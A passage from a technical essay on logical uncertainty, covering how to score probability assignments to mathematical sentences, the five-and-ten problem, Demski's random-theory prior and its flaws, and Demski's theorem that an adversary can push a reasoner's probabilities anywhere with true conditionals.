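| Hostile | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | five | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Corrected | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | ten | 0.0002 | 1.9602 |
| Honest | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | ten | 1.9602 | 0.0002 |

Suppose first that the agent will take the five regardless of the probabilities these functions assign, perhaps because it decides using some other module. The hostile and corrected functions each give 0.99 to the one true sentence and 0.01 to one false sentence, so both have a Brier penalty of 0.01² + 0.01². Yet the hostile function implies that taking the ten would pay nothing, and the corrected function implies that it would pay ten dollars. Moving a probability of 0.01 from one false sentence to another therefore reverses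 the recommendation without changing the score.

The logarithmic score gives the same tie. In Yudkowsky's version, it depends only on the probability assigned to what actually happened, and he says explicitly that how the player divides the rest of the money among the losing colours doesn't matter. But everything the agent needs to know about the ten is in how the function divides that remaining one percent.

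Scoring more sentences doesn't help. A judge could include every combination of the six sentences, such as "U()=0" or "A()=10 → U()=0", all with equal weight. Swapping the payoffs 0 and 10 in the sentences about taking the ten turns the hostile function into the corrected one. The swap only reorders the list of combinations, and it changes no truth values because the agent doesn't take the ten. So the two functions still get equal total scores. The judge could break the tie by giving "A()=10 and U()=10" less weight than "A()=10 and U()=0", but would first have to know that taking the ten pays ten dollars.

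An agent that follows the hostile function takes the five, and one that follows the honest function takes the ten, but the penalty is 0.0002w in both cases. A judge who scores each function in the situation it brings about therefore can't tell the two functions apart, although the first agent ends up with half as much money as the second.

The corrected function does far worse than either. It gives 99% probability to the agent taking the five, but leads the agent to take the ten, so its penalty is 1.9602w, nearly ten thousand times the hostile function's. To keep the hostile function's good score, an author who corrects its mistake about the ten must also predict that the agent will change its mind.

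We could instead score a module by how much money its user makes. This separates the hostile function, which earns its user five dollars, from the other two, which earn ten. Pruss (2021) considers scores of this kind, where the score is the payoff you would get by deciding rationally using your probabilities. They are proper but not strictly proper, and adding a tiny multiple of the Brier score makes them strictly proper. But in his example, someone with truer probabilities chooses a wager that pays $1, when less true probabilities would have led them to one that pays $2. A good payoff on one decision may just be luck, so even a strictly proper score can rank a function that is closer to the truth below one that is further away.

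### Comparing functions in every possible world

These scores also support an argument for coherence that doesn't depend on what anyone expects. Suppose a bettor gives 0.7 to "the digit is even" and 0.5 to "the digit is odd", which add up to 1.2. Taking 0.1 off each leaves 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1. The total Brier penalty falls from 0.34 to 0.32 if the digit is even and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it is odd, so the bettor could have known in advance that the coherent pair would do better.

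In general, one function accuracy-dominates another over a set of possible worlds if it has a lower penalty in every world. The proof for the Brier score is geometrical. The bettor's two numbers give a point in a square. The corner (1, 0) is the world where the digit is even, and the corner (0, 1) is the world where it is odd. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the true world. The coherent pairs lie on the line between the two corners. Moving an incoherent point onto that line at a right angle brings it closer to both corners. By Pythagoras, the penalty in each world falls by the squared length of the move, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

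De Finetti proved a general result of this kind, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used the idea to argue that rational people must be coherent. In 2009, Predd and colleagues extended de Finetti's theorem to every continuous, strictly proper score that is a sum of scores for individual sentences. According to their theorem, as stated in Pettigrew's *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020), a function avoids being dominated exactly when it is a weighted average of the worlds. Each world is treated as a list with a 1 for every sentence true in it and a 0 for every sentence false in it. If the worlds are the logically possible ones, these weighted averages are the coherent functions.

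The trouble for mathematics is deciding which worlds to include. The judge imagined so far knows which sentences of arithmetic are true and compares every function with that one list. With a single world, the only weighted average is the list itself, so the truth dominates every other function. The bettor who gives each digit 0.1 has a penalty of 0.9w, compared with 0 for the right answer. By this standard the bettor is irrational for not knowing a digit that nobody can compute. MacFie (2017) makes a related point in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, that when a single mathematical question is scored, the best answer is obviously its truth value.

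The digit is the same in every world where the axioms of arithmetic hold, so including all of those worlds doesn't help. Pettigrew therefore follows a 1967 proposal by the philosopher Ian Hacking and includes every world that is "personally possible" for the reasoner, meaning one they haven't yet ruled out by experience, reasoning or anything else. He argues that being rational means doing your best from your own limited perspective. You can choose a worse option without being irrational if seeing that another was better took information you didn't have.

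For the bettor on π there are now ten worlds, one for each digit. Giving 0.1 to every digit is a weighted average of the ten, so nothing dominates it. But nothing dominates a function that gives 0.99 to the digit being 3 either, because dominance can only rule out numbers that don't add up to 1.

If the reasoner has ruled out very little, dominance may not exclude anything. Pettigrew gives the example of someone with opinions about three sentences A, B and C, where C is "A or B" but the person hasn't noticed. There are eight worlds, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and no assignment of probabilities is dominated. The person may even think C less likely than A. Once they notice that C is "A or B", four worlds remain, and C must be at least as probable as A and at least as probable as B, but no more probable than the sum of the two. If they then learn that A and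 B can't both be true, the probability of C must equal that sum.

Dogramaci (2018) worries in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* that this makes the standard empty, because for any proposition, there may be someone who can't rule out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that even if there is no sentence everybody must be certain of, each person has ruled out some worlds and must be certain of the sentences true in all the worlds that remain. I think this reply works, though it means a module that does less reasoning faces an easier test.

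The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that these worlds describe ignorance at all. When he fails to see that his chess move allows an easy checkmate, he asks which impossible situation he has in mind when he thinks the move is safe. Is it one where his opponent can't move a bishop? He thinks he already has the information to work out that the move is unsafe, but can't get at the answer. That seems right about the chess player, but a judge can still use the worlds to identify which probabilities a reasoner could have improved.

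Dethier argues in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic* that concern for truth alone won't settle which worlds to include either. If we exclude worlds that break the laws of logic because they couldn't be actual, we should also exclude worlds that are impossible for reasons people can learn only by observation. Rational people would then have to be certain of facts they had no evidence for. Dethier concludes that the choice must depend on what evidence people have, as well as on truth.

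In the five-and-ten problem, the choice of worlds decides whether dominance catches the hostile function. If all six combinations of action and payoff are possible as far as the reasoner knows, the hostile function is a weighted average of two of them and nothing dominates it. Suppose instead the reasoner has proved that the payoff equals the amount taken. Only two worlds remain, one where the agent takes the five and gets 5, and one where it takes the ten and gets 10. The hostile function still has 0.01 on an impossible combination. A function that gives 0.995 to the first world and 0.005 to the second has a lower Brier penalty in both:

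- If the agent takes the five, the penalty is 0.00005w instead of 0.0002w.
- If the agent takes the ten, it is 1.98005w instead of 1.9802w.

So dominance can identify a hostile function when the reasoner has been able to work out the payoffs. But an agent that follows the better function takes the ten and gets a penalty of 1.98005w, while an agent that follows the hostile one takes the five and gets a penalty of 0.0002w. Although the better function scores better in every world, it gets a far worse score in the world it brings about than the hostile function gets in its own. Dominance compares two functions in the same world, so it doesn't show which will score better when switching functions also changes the world.

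### Does the choice of score assume its conclusion?

Norton argues that the dominance argument is circular. He replaces the square in the Brier score with other powers and finds that, with more than two outcomes, only the power 2 favours coherent probabilities, and even 1.99 or 2.01 gives a different result.

A score can reward a higher probability for the true digit and lower ones for the false digits, yet still favour numbers that aren't probabilities. If the penalty is the cube of the distance from the truth, giving 0.1 to each of the ten digits leads to a total penalty of 0.738w, whichever digit is right. Giving 0.25 to each leads to a total of only 0.5625w, although the ten numbers then add up to 2.5. With the absolute penalty (power 1), giving 0 to every digit leads to a smaller total than giving 0.1 to every digit. Norton concludes that we can conclude very little from a concern for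 accuracy until someone picks a particular score, and that people pick strictly proper ones because these favour probabilities.

Joyce's defence starts with a fair die. Surely someone could reasonably give each face a probability of 1/6, so a score shouldn't rule that out in advance. If we also want reasonable people to expect their own probabilities to score best, we arrive at strictly proper scores. Norton replies that this requirement is stronger than it looks, because a score that accommodates probabilities in this way rules out everything else.

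A better reply may be to argue for coherence without scoring probabilities. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines an agent who has beliefs but no probabilities. She gains R for each true belief and loses W for each false one, and she compares sets of beliefs across the situations she can't rule out. If another set does at least as well as hers in every situation and better in some, she shouldn't keep hers.

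Probabilities then summarize her beliefs. Believing a sentence with probability p has an expected value of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is above W/(R + W). If the penalty W for a false belief is nine times the reward R for a true one, that threshold is 0.9. If she believes exactly the sentences that some coherent probability function puts above the threshold, no other set of beliefs can do better in every situation. A set that did would also have a higher expected value, but hers already has the highest possible.

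Easwaran's argument has no exponent to adjust, so Norton's main example doesn't apply to it. But the argument is unfinished, and Easwaran says it would be stronger if he could prove some mathematical conjectures. It also adds up the values of separate beliefs, which Norton objects to as well.

The charge of circularity matters less for judging a module than it does for Joyce. Norton accepts strictly proper scores when the aim is to get someone to report probabilities they already have. A user who will compute expected payoffs wants probabilities, so it is reasonable to use a score designed for probabilities. But the user can't then cite that score as independent evidence that a good module must be coherent.

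### Which sentences should count most

Norton objects to adding penalties because a sum can hide one large error. Five penalties of 0.1 add up to 0.5, and so do four penalties of 0.01 and one of 0.46. Whether these are equally bad surely depends on what the sentence with the 0.46 penalty was about.

Suppose a judge scores two modules on 1,000 true sentences, each with weight 0.001. Of these, 990 are routine arithmetic and 10 state the payoffs of actions the user is considering. Module A assigns probability 0.99 to each routine sentence but only 0.1 to each of the ten that matter. Module B assigns 0.9 to each routine sentence and 0.99 to each of those ten.

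| | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier penalty from the 990 routine sentences | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Brier penalty from the 10 payoff sentences | 0.0081 | 0.000001 |
| Total Brier penalty | 0.0082 | 0.0099 |
| Total logarithmic penalty | 0.033 | 0.104 |

Module A does better under both scores, although it is badly wrong about every payoff, because a little extra confidence about 990 easy sentences outweighs ten serious mistakes.

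Giving the ten payoff sentences half of the total weight reverses the ranking, with Brier penalties of 0.405 for A and 0.005 for B. But the judge has to know in advance which sentences will matter. With infinitely many sentences, some must get almost no weight. If the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the sentences after the twentieth together have less than a millionth of the weight. A module could assign probabilities of 0 or 1 that are correct for the first twenty sentences and wrong for all the rest, and its Brier penalty would still be below 0.000001. Its logarithmic penalty would be infinite, because a single wrong answer given with certainty is enough to make it so. But if the module instead gave each true sentence after the twentieth a probability of 0.01, its logarithmic penalty would be less than 0.000005.

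Letting the module choose its own questions is worse. The forum wiki entry *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers* warns that people scored by their average Brier score have an incentive to answer only questions they know more about than usual, and are hard to compare with others who may have had easier questions.

Judging a module by its worst answer would avoid choosing weights, but MacFie points out that assigning 0.5 to every sentence is then the best policy unless the module can solve the problem exactly. That policy has a Brier penalty of 0.25 on every sentence, while a module that is even slightly on the wrong side of 0.5 once has a larger worst penalty. MacFie suggests averaging over questions, weighted by how often mathematicians meet them in practice. This is sensible for someone who wants to know which large numbers are prime, but it is harder to apply to a module that advises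 an agent, because the agent may need to know about an action it has never taken.

Changing the overall emphasis will not separate the hostile function's score from the honest one's. A judge who ignored the rest of mathematics and divided all the weight equally among the six combinations of action and payoff would give both functions the same penalty, 0.0002 times 1/6.

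## Is internal consistency a good enough test?

All the scores so far need a judge who knows which sentences are true, and someone who already knew that wouldn't need a module. Checking whether a function's probabilities are consistent with each other takes much less knowledge. Without computing the digit, we can tell that the bettor who gave 0.7 to "the digit is even" and 0.5 to "the digit is odd" made a mistake, because the two probabilities add up to more than 1.

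Full coherence is too strict a test because it rules out the one-in-ten bet on each digit. The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1967 that, to comply with the theory, a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) quote the passage in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*. Several writers have since proposed ways for a reasoner to be partly consistent, or to measure how inconsistent it is.

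### Consistency within a finite set of sentences

In 2004, the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed giving probabilities only to a finite set of sentences. As Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes the proposal, a reasoner's beliefs have to be consistent only with chains of deduction that stay inside the set. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013, gives a definition along these lines. Let S be the set of sentences a mathematician keeps in mind. It contains a tautology, and it contains the negation of each of its members. A function P on S is coherent if it meets the usual three conditions, with two of them relaxed:

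- The splitting rule applies only when all three of its sentences are in S.
- Equivalent sentences must get the same probability only if someone can write out the proof of their equivalence using only sentences in S.

The bettor on π can be coherent because proofs have to stay inside S. The proof that the far digit is a 7 uses an enormous number of lines that are not in S, so the bettor can give each possible digit a probability of 0.1.

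The relaxed splitting rule creates a loophole. Let D be "the digit is even" and G be "N is prime". Suppose S contains D and "D and G", but not "D and not G". A function that assigns 0.5 to D and 0.7 to "D and G" then passes, even though "D and G" entails D and so cannot be more probable than D. If we add "D and not G" to S, the function fails, because the new sentence would need a probability of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Whoever chooses S can therefore hide a mistake by leaving out the sentence that would expose it.

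Seidenfeld and colleagues object that weakened rules like Gaifman's are still too strict, because a person's actual uncertainty about mathematics doesn't have to follow any of them. For example, someone can have every line of a short proof in mind and still not notice that the last line follows from the others.

Paul Christiano's paper *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* has a similar aim. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), it suggests a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them. The main technical difficulty is relaxing logical consistency enough for a reasoner with limited powers while still allowing useful inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues group this work with earlier proposals by Hacking and Demski. They say all three require P(A) to be at most P(B) only after someone has proved that A implies B.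 This leaves open what the probabilities should be before there is a proof.

The post *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* has an answer to that. It imagines a robot with ten seconds to guess the last digit of the trillionth prime. The robot proves what it can and then spreads its probability as evenly as the proved facts allow. Suppose there are three statements A, B and C, exactly one of which is true, and the robot establishes this one step at a time:

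| Latest fact proved | Combinations of truth values left | P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 4/8 |
| at least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1/3 |

At every stage, the robot's probabilities are consistent with everything it has proved. But if A is the true statement, the robot is further from the right answer after proving three theorems than after proving one, because its probability for A falls from 0.57 to 0.25.

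### The chance of passing a random check

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a measure that Vladimir Slepnev and Christiano considered in September 2013. They started from a method for building random theories. The method goes through all possible axioms in turn, skips those that the theory already settles, and flips a coin to decide whether to add each of the others or its negation. A reasoner with limited time can't tell whether a theory already settles an axiom, so they tried checking only for short proofs of contradiction. The process could then get stuck, because sometimes both the axiom and its negation led to a short contradiction.

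An alternative is to grade complete theories, which contain every sentence or its negation and may be inconsistent. A theory's quality is the probability that it satisfies a local consistency constraint drawn at random from a fixed distribution over all such constraints. A statement's quality is the highest quality of any theory that contains it.

Suppose a program computes a digit in ten steps and gets 7. Let L0 describe the program's starting state, L1 its state after one step, and so on up to L10, which states that the digit is 7. There are eleven constraints, each equally likely to be picked. One requires L0 to be in the theory, and the other ten each require that if a given line is in the theory, the next one is too.

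- A theory that contains all eleven lines satisfies every constraint, so "the digit is 7" has quality 1.
- A theory that denies L10 must break at least one constraint. The best one accepts L0 to L9 and breaks only the last constraint, so "the digit is not 7" has quality 10/11, or about 0.91.

With a million steps instead of ten, the false statement would have quality 0.999999. These numbers add up to far more than 1, so nobody should bet at them. Slepnev and Christiano wanted to use them to make sense of statements such as "if this digit of π were different, the agent would do that". They tried defining "A counterfactually implies B" to mean that "A and B" has the same quality as A. The idea is that the most consistent theory containing A also contains B.

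On a short enough list of constraints, this definition solves the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent takes the five, and use five equally likely constraints:

1. The agent's code returns 5.
2. The agent returns only one amount.
3. The payoff is only one amount.
4. If the agent takes 5, the payoff is 5.
5. If the agent takes 10, the payoff is 10.

A theory in which the agent takes the ten and gets 10 breaks only the first constraint, so its quality is 4/5. Any theory in which the agent takes the ten and gets 0 breaks at least two, so its quality is at most 3/5. Taking the ten therefore counterfactually implies a payoff of 10 and doesn't imply a payoff of 0, although both material conditionals are true.

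But the definition fails when A neither proves nor disproves B. Let A be Peano arithmetic and B the sentence that expresses A's consistency. Assume, as nearly everyone does, that the axioms are true of the whole numbers.

1. Peano arithmetic is consistent, so some complete and consistent theory contains it, and its quality is 1.
2. The consistency sentence is true, so adding it to the axioms creates no contradiction. The combination also has quality 1.
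3. The consistency sentence is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, so adding its negation creates no contradiction either. This combination has quality 1 too.

Both combinations have the same quality as Peano arithmetic alone, so by the definition, arithmetic counterfactually implies both that it is consistent and that it is inconsistent. The notes reject the definition for this reason.

We could require "A and B" to have a higher quality than "A and not B". This would be better, because arithmetic would then imply neither its consistency nor its inconsistency. But an agent would get no answer about any action whose payoff the axioms leave open, whereas the original definition would give it every answer at once.

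### Energy and temperature

Vanessa Kosoy's post *Logical thermodynamics* borrows a formula from the physics of heat. A hot gas spreads over many states, and a cold one settles into the states with the lowest energy. Kosoy starts with probability fields, which are functions that obey the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not" but need not give theorems of arithmetic high probabilities.

Each probability field has an energy E(p). It depends on how p fits the evidence about each sentence, such as a proof, and long pieces of evidence contribute less than short ones. The final probability of φ is a weighted average over all probability fields:

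P(φ) = ∫ e^(−E(p)/T) p(φ) / ∫ e^(−E(p)/T)

The temperature T controls how much logical uncertainty the reasoner has. When T is high, all fields have nearly the same weight. As T approaches 0, only the fields with the lowest energy matter.

Take a single sentence φ that has a short proof, and suppose for illustration that E(p) = 1 − p(φ), so that energy rises as a field doubts φ. The average then works out as follows:

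| Temperature T | P(φ) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.508 |
| 1 | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 |

If φ has only a very long proof, which contributes a thousandth as much energy, its probability is still just 0.508 at T = 0.01. In the comments on the post, Kosoy expects that a sentence whose shortest evidence is very long will probably end up close to one half. One half is sensible for "the far digit is even", but it would be a bad answer for "N is prime", which should get a probability of around 1 in 230 based on the frequency of primes near 10^100.

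At any temperature, P(φ) and P(not φ) add to 1, because that is true of every field in the average. Kosoy calls the construction a sketch. It still lacks proofs that the integrals are well defined for infinitely many sentences and that the result at T = 0 is coherent for consistent theories.

### How much can an inconsistent bettor lose?

Rounding coherent probabilities may make them incoherent, whether someone rounds to ten decimal places or to two. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask whether both people are equally irrational. They measure the difference by the size of the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the bookmaker a gain. The rate of incoherence is that guaranteed gain divided by an amount called the escrow, which reflects how much is at risk in the bets.

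In one example, exactly one of three events will happen, and a bettor gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The bettor will therefore pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for tickets that each pay $1 if the corresponding event happens.

- The bookmaker sells the bettor all three tickets for $1.50 and pays out $1, for a certain gain of 50 cents. The bettor's possible losses on the separate tickets add up to $1.50, so the rate of loss is 0.50/1.50, or 1/3.
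- The bookmaker could instead sell only the first two tickets, for $1.30, and gain at least 30 cents. The bookmaker's own possible losses on these are 40 and 30 cents, so the bookmaker's rate of gain is 0.30/0.70, or 3/7. Selling all three would give the bookmaker a rate of only 1/3.

For a set of probabilities like this, a judge can calculate the rate without knowing which event will happen. But for a single mathematical sentence, such as "the far digit is a 7", any probability below 1 is incoherent by itself if the sentence is true. The rate of loss is then 1 whether the bettor gives the sentence 0.1 or 0.999, because in both cases the bettor is certain to lose the whole amount at risk.

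For such cases the three statisticians use a neutral version, which divides by the size of the stake. The rate for a single sentence becomes |t − x|, the distance between its truth value and its probability. This is the absolute penalty again, so it favours reporting 0 for every digit. Once the axioms of arithmetic count as part of consistency, a judge also has to know whether a sentence is true to measure inconsistency, which the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

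Seidenfeld and colleagues use the rate mainly to show that an incoherent reasoner can improve. They imagine a statistician who knows π to only five decimal places. A point chosen at random inside a circle lands in the inscribed square with probability 2/π, so she can learn about π by counting how many random points land in the square. Since 2/π is a constant, spreading probability over several values for it is incoherent. If she updates by Bayes's rule anyway, her probabilities will almost surely concentrate on 2/π, and the neutral rate will fall to 0.

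Another difficulty is that Dutch book arguments assume somebody eventually settles every bet, which may never happen in mathematics. The post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* takes this point from an earlier paper on intuitionistic probability. Suppose a bettor gives 0.4 to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and 0.4 to its negation. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on each for 80 cents in total, expecting one of them to pay $1. But if nobody ever proves or refutes the conjecture, neither ticket pays and the bookmaker loses 80 cents. If the bettor gave 0.6 to each, the bookmaker would profit even if the bets were never settled, because he could sell both tickets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

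The argument therefore shows only that the probabilities of two incompatible sentences must not add up to more than the probability of "one or the other". They may add up to less. According to the post, this does not prove that coherence is wrong, since coherent functions also meet the weaker condition.

### Demski's random theories

All these measures are too weak a test of a module. In the five-and-ten problem, the hostile function is coherent for someone who has not yet worked out what taking the ten would pay, and so are the corrected and honest functions that recommend the opposite action.

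The hostile function may seem like a special case, since an adversary designed it. Demski designed a prior, an assignment of probabilities to use before any evidence comes in, with good intentions. It comes from a process that builds a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely than longer ones.
2. If the sentence contradicts those already in the theory, throw it away. Otherwise add it.
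3. Go back to the first step, and continue forever.

The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. In Hahn's version, the chance of drawing a sentence of length ℓ is proportional to 2^−ℓ, so each extra symbol halves that chance.

Take a tiny language with six sentences, "X", "not X", "Y", "not Y", "X and Y" and "not (X and Y)", and suppose for simplicity that all six are equally likely. The first draw affects the chance that X ends up in the theory:

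| First sentence drawn | Chance that X ends up in the theory |
|---|---|
| X | 1 |
| not X | 0 |
| Y | 1/2 |
| not Y | 1/2 |
| X and Y | 1 |
| not (X and Y) | 3/8 |

In the last row, four later draws can add something new to the theory. Drawing X adds X. Drawing "not X" rules X out, and so does drawing Y, because the theory already denies "X and Y". Drawing "not Y" leaves X with an even chance. The average chance of X is therefore 3/8. Averaging the whole table gives P(X) = 9/16. The same method gives 16/48 for "X and Y" and 11/48 for "X and not Y", which add up to 27/48, or 9/16, as the splitting rule requires.

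Demski proves that the prior is coherent in general. A provable sentence never contradicts a consistent theory, so the process never rejects it and is certain to add it eventually. The process never adds a refutable sentence. If A is in the theory and A implies B, anything that contradicts B also contradicts A, so the process eventually adds B too.

No program can run the process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates it by building many random theories and searching each for contradictions, with a longer search for each new theory. The share of theories that contain a sentence approaches the sentence's probability under the prior. If a sentence's proof is too long for the search to find, the approximation treats the sentence like any other unproved one.

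Suppose no axiom mentions a property F, and a reasoner finds that one number after another has it. Demski admits that under his prior, the probability that every number has F doesn't approach 1, however many examples the reasoner sees. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) constructs coherent priors that do let a reasoner confirm universal statements this way. Two coherent reasoners can therefore see the same examples and permanently disagree about the rule, and a consistency test gives no reason to prefer either one.

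### Ninety percent of 10^100 statements

Christiano found a worse problem with Demski's prior, and Hahn wrote it up. Suppose the statements φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are logically unrelated to each other and to everything else, and each is the same length as its negation. The process is then as likely to draw φ(n) as "not φ(n)", so the prior gives each statement a probability of 1/2. That seems right for statements we know nothing about.

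If we learn only that exactly 90% of the first 10^100 statements are true, we should presumably give each a probability of about 0.9. The prior's probabilities after this update depend only on the random theories that contain the 90% statement. In nearly all of them, the process drew that statement before drawing many of the φ's. It could instead have drawn an enormous number of φ's and their negations first, with exactly 90% coming out true by luck, but that is far less likely.

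With the 90% statement in place, the process continues like this:

1. It draws φ's and their negations, and each new one is true or false with equal chance, as before.
2. After about 2 × 10^99 of them, roughly half are false, which uses up the 10^99 false ones that the 90% statement allows.
3. From then on, any further negation would contradict the theory, so the remaining 8 × 10^99 statements are all true.

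The result is correct on average, since 20% of the statements have probability 0.5 and 80% have probability 1, which averages to 0.9. If the process drew the statements in a random order, each would have a 0.9 chance of being true. But it tends to draw short sentences first. The statement φ(0) is very short, so the process almost always draws it while the coin is still fair, which leaves φ(0) with a probability of about 0.5.

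The same thing happens to some statements about enormous numbers. Hahn defines a number c by multiplying π by a tower of powers of 7, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by 10^100. Written in decimal, c may have a hundred digits, but its description is much shorter, so φ(c) also gets a probability of about 0.5.

In a version with ten statements, suppose exactly nine are true, and ignore compound sentences such as "φ(1) and φ(2)". The first statement the process comes to is true with probability 0.5. The second is false only if the first was true and the coin came up false, so it is true with probability 0.75. The third gets 0.875, and the last two get 0.998 each. The ten probabilities still average exactly 0.9.

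Hahn describes the prior as extremely confident that short statements are counterexamples to the trend. That is a little strong for a probability of 0.5, but the error is expensive. Someone who trusts the prior would pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if φ(0) is false. If short statements follow the trend like the others, the ticket is worth 10 cents. A hundred such tickets, each on a different short statement, would cost $40 and pay back about $10. This is not a Dutch book, because all hundred statements might be false and the buyer isn't certain to lose, so a test of consistency alone would not detect the error.

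Demski's prior treats short statements differently because the process draws them early, even when nothing connects them to other statements. One possible defence is that small cases are often exceptions in mathematics, as 2 is the only even prime. But people learned this by looking at numbers, and it applies to some properties and not others.

### Three proposed repairs

Christiano suggested choosing the coherent function with the highest value of an entropy-like sum, where entropy is a measure of how uncertain a distribution is. In the naive version, each sentence in the set contributes −P(φ) log P(φ), multiplied by its weight 2^−ℓ. (Hahn prints the formula without the minus sign, but maximizing it in that form would push every probability towards 0 or 1.)

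The naive version seems to have the same fault. Take ten unrelated statements again, with exactly nine true, and suppose one is two symbols shorter than the rest and so has four times the weight of each of the others. If we count only these statements and their negations, the sum is highest when the short statement gets a probability of about 0.65 and the others get about 0.93. Uncertainty about a short statement adds more to the sum, so the method keeps the short statement uncertain and makes the long ones nearly certain.

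Hahn thinks it more promising to have the reasoner learn that "a φ drawn at random, with short ones more likely, is true with probability 90%" instead of "90% of the φ's are true". Short statements would then count for most of the 90%, so they could no longer all be exceptions. But the formal language has no symbols for the weights that the process uses to draw sentences. Hahn thinks it may be possible to add them and extend the definition of coherence to match.

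Workshop participants also discussed compression. A sequence of truth values that is 90% true can be described in a little under half as many bits as an equally long sequence of fair coin flips. If the process drew groups of sentences at once, or favoured sentences that express a lot in few symbols, it might pick up this pattern without further help. Hahn considers this less promising and says that none of the ideas is polished enough to be a complete proposal.

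Later work at MIRI treats two parts of the problem separately. The first is recognizing logical relations, so that a reasoner who sees that A implies B makes B at least as probable as A. The second is recognizing frequencies, so that a reasoner who can't check a claim, but knows that 90% of similar claims have been true, assigns it a probability of 90%. Coherence covers only the first part, and the second also requires deciding which claims count as similar.

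## Can a series of true conditionals push a probability anywhere?

In the five-and-ten problem, an adversary wrote the module. Suppose instead that an honest author writes it, gives it sensible starting probabilities, and has it update by Bayes's rule whenever it learns a theorem. The adversary can only choose which theorems to show the module. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* (2016) proves that the adversary can still push the probability of an unproved statement as close to 0 or 1 as it likes, and back again as often as it likes. Demski calls a reasoner "trollable" if someone can do this to it.

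### Halving the odds

Let A be Goldbach's conjecture, to which the reasoner gives a probability of p. Let B be "the 10^100th digit of π is odd", and suppose the adversary has computed the digit and found it odd. The reasoner hasn't computed it and sees no connection with Goldbach's conjecture, so it gives B a probability of 1/2 whether or not A is true.

The adversary now proves "if A then B". Unlike a spurious conditional, this one is true because its second part is true. The reasoner updates as follows:

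1. The conditional rules out "A and not B", which had a probability of p/2.
2. The remaining cases had a total probability of 1 − p/2, of which "A and B" had p/2.
3. The new probability of A is therefore (p/2) / (1 − p/2) = p/(2 − p).

If p was 1/2, it falls to 1/3. Repeating the same conditional would not change it further, because B is now certain given A. But the adversary can move on to the next digit of π and say "odd" or "even", whichever is correct. Each new digit halves the odds on A, so the probability of A falls from 1/3 to 1/5, 1/9 and 1/17. After twenty digits it is about one in a million.

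To push the probability back up, the adversary proves conditionals such as "if Goldbach's conjecture is false, the next digit is even". Each one halves the odds against the conjecture, so four of them bring its probability from 1/17 back to 1/2, and four more raise it to 16/17.

If the adversary had proved that the digit is odd, the probability of A would have stayed at p. "B" entails "if A then B", so the adversary changes the probability of A by giving the reasoner less information than it could. A human reading the proof would probably notice that it computes a digit without using Goldbach's conjecture, but the reasoner in the theorem updates only on the conclusion.

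### Why no single step is a mistake

Mathematicians make similar updates. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The paradox follows from the axiom of choice, and learning this may reasonably make someone less confident in the axiom.

The reasoner also should not expect the first conditional to lower its probability for A on average. With p = 1/2, it gives "if A then B" a probability of 3/4. If it learns that the conditional is true, its probability for A falls to 1/3. If it learns that the conditional is false, A must be true, so its probability for A rises to 1. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, the same as before.

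Four such conditionals in a row won't look suspicious either. They are all true if A is false, so the reasoner gives at least a 1/2 chance (exactly 17/32) to all four being true. The swing back up is more surprising, because once the probability of A is 1/17, the reasoner gives only a 1/16 chance that the eight conditionals needed to raise it to 16/17 are all true. The reasoner gives probability 0 to swinging like this forever, yet the adversary can make that happen.

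A series of true conditionals can push a probability anywhere because a reasoner whose probabilities are computable and obey the laws of probability gives probability 0 to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. So a list of real theorems may change its probabilities in ways it considers impossible.

### What the theorem assumes

The simpler version of the result, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, makes three assumptions about the probability function:

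- It is computable, so a program can work out its values.
- It is propositionally coherent. It obeys the laws of probability for "and", "or", "not" and "if… then", but it need not recognize what follows from the axioms of arithmetic.
- It is weakly non-dogmatic, which means that it gives no theorem of Peano arithmetic a probability of 0.

If a sentence has a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some sequence of theorems of Peano arithmetic can push that probability as low or as high as one likes.

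Demski's main version replaces propositional coherence with coherence in GLS, a logic with a symbol for "it is provable that" and a rule that whatever is provable is true. The reasoner updates on "t is provable" instead of on t. If it gives "x has no disproof" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, updating on some theorem in this way will at least halve the odds of that statement. Since x entails "x has no disproof", repeating this pushes the probability of x down too. To push it up, the adversary needs "x is provable" to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Demski also proves that the probabilities of some sentences can always be pushed in both directions, so an adversary who inserts extra theorems between the reasoner's other updates can prevent its probabilities from converging.

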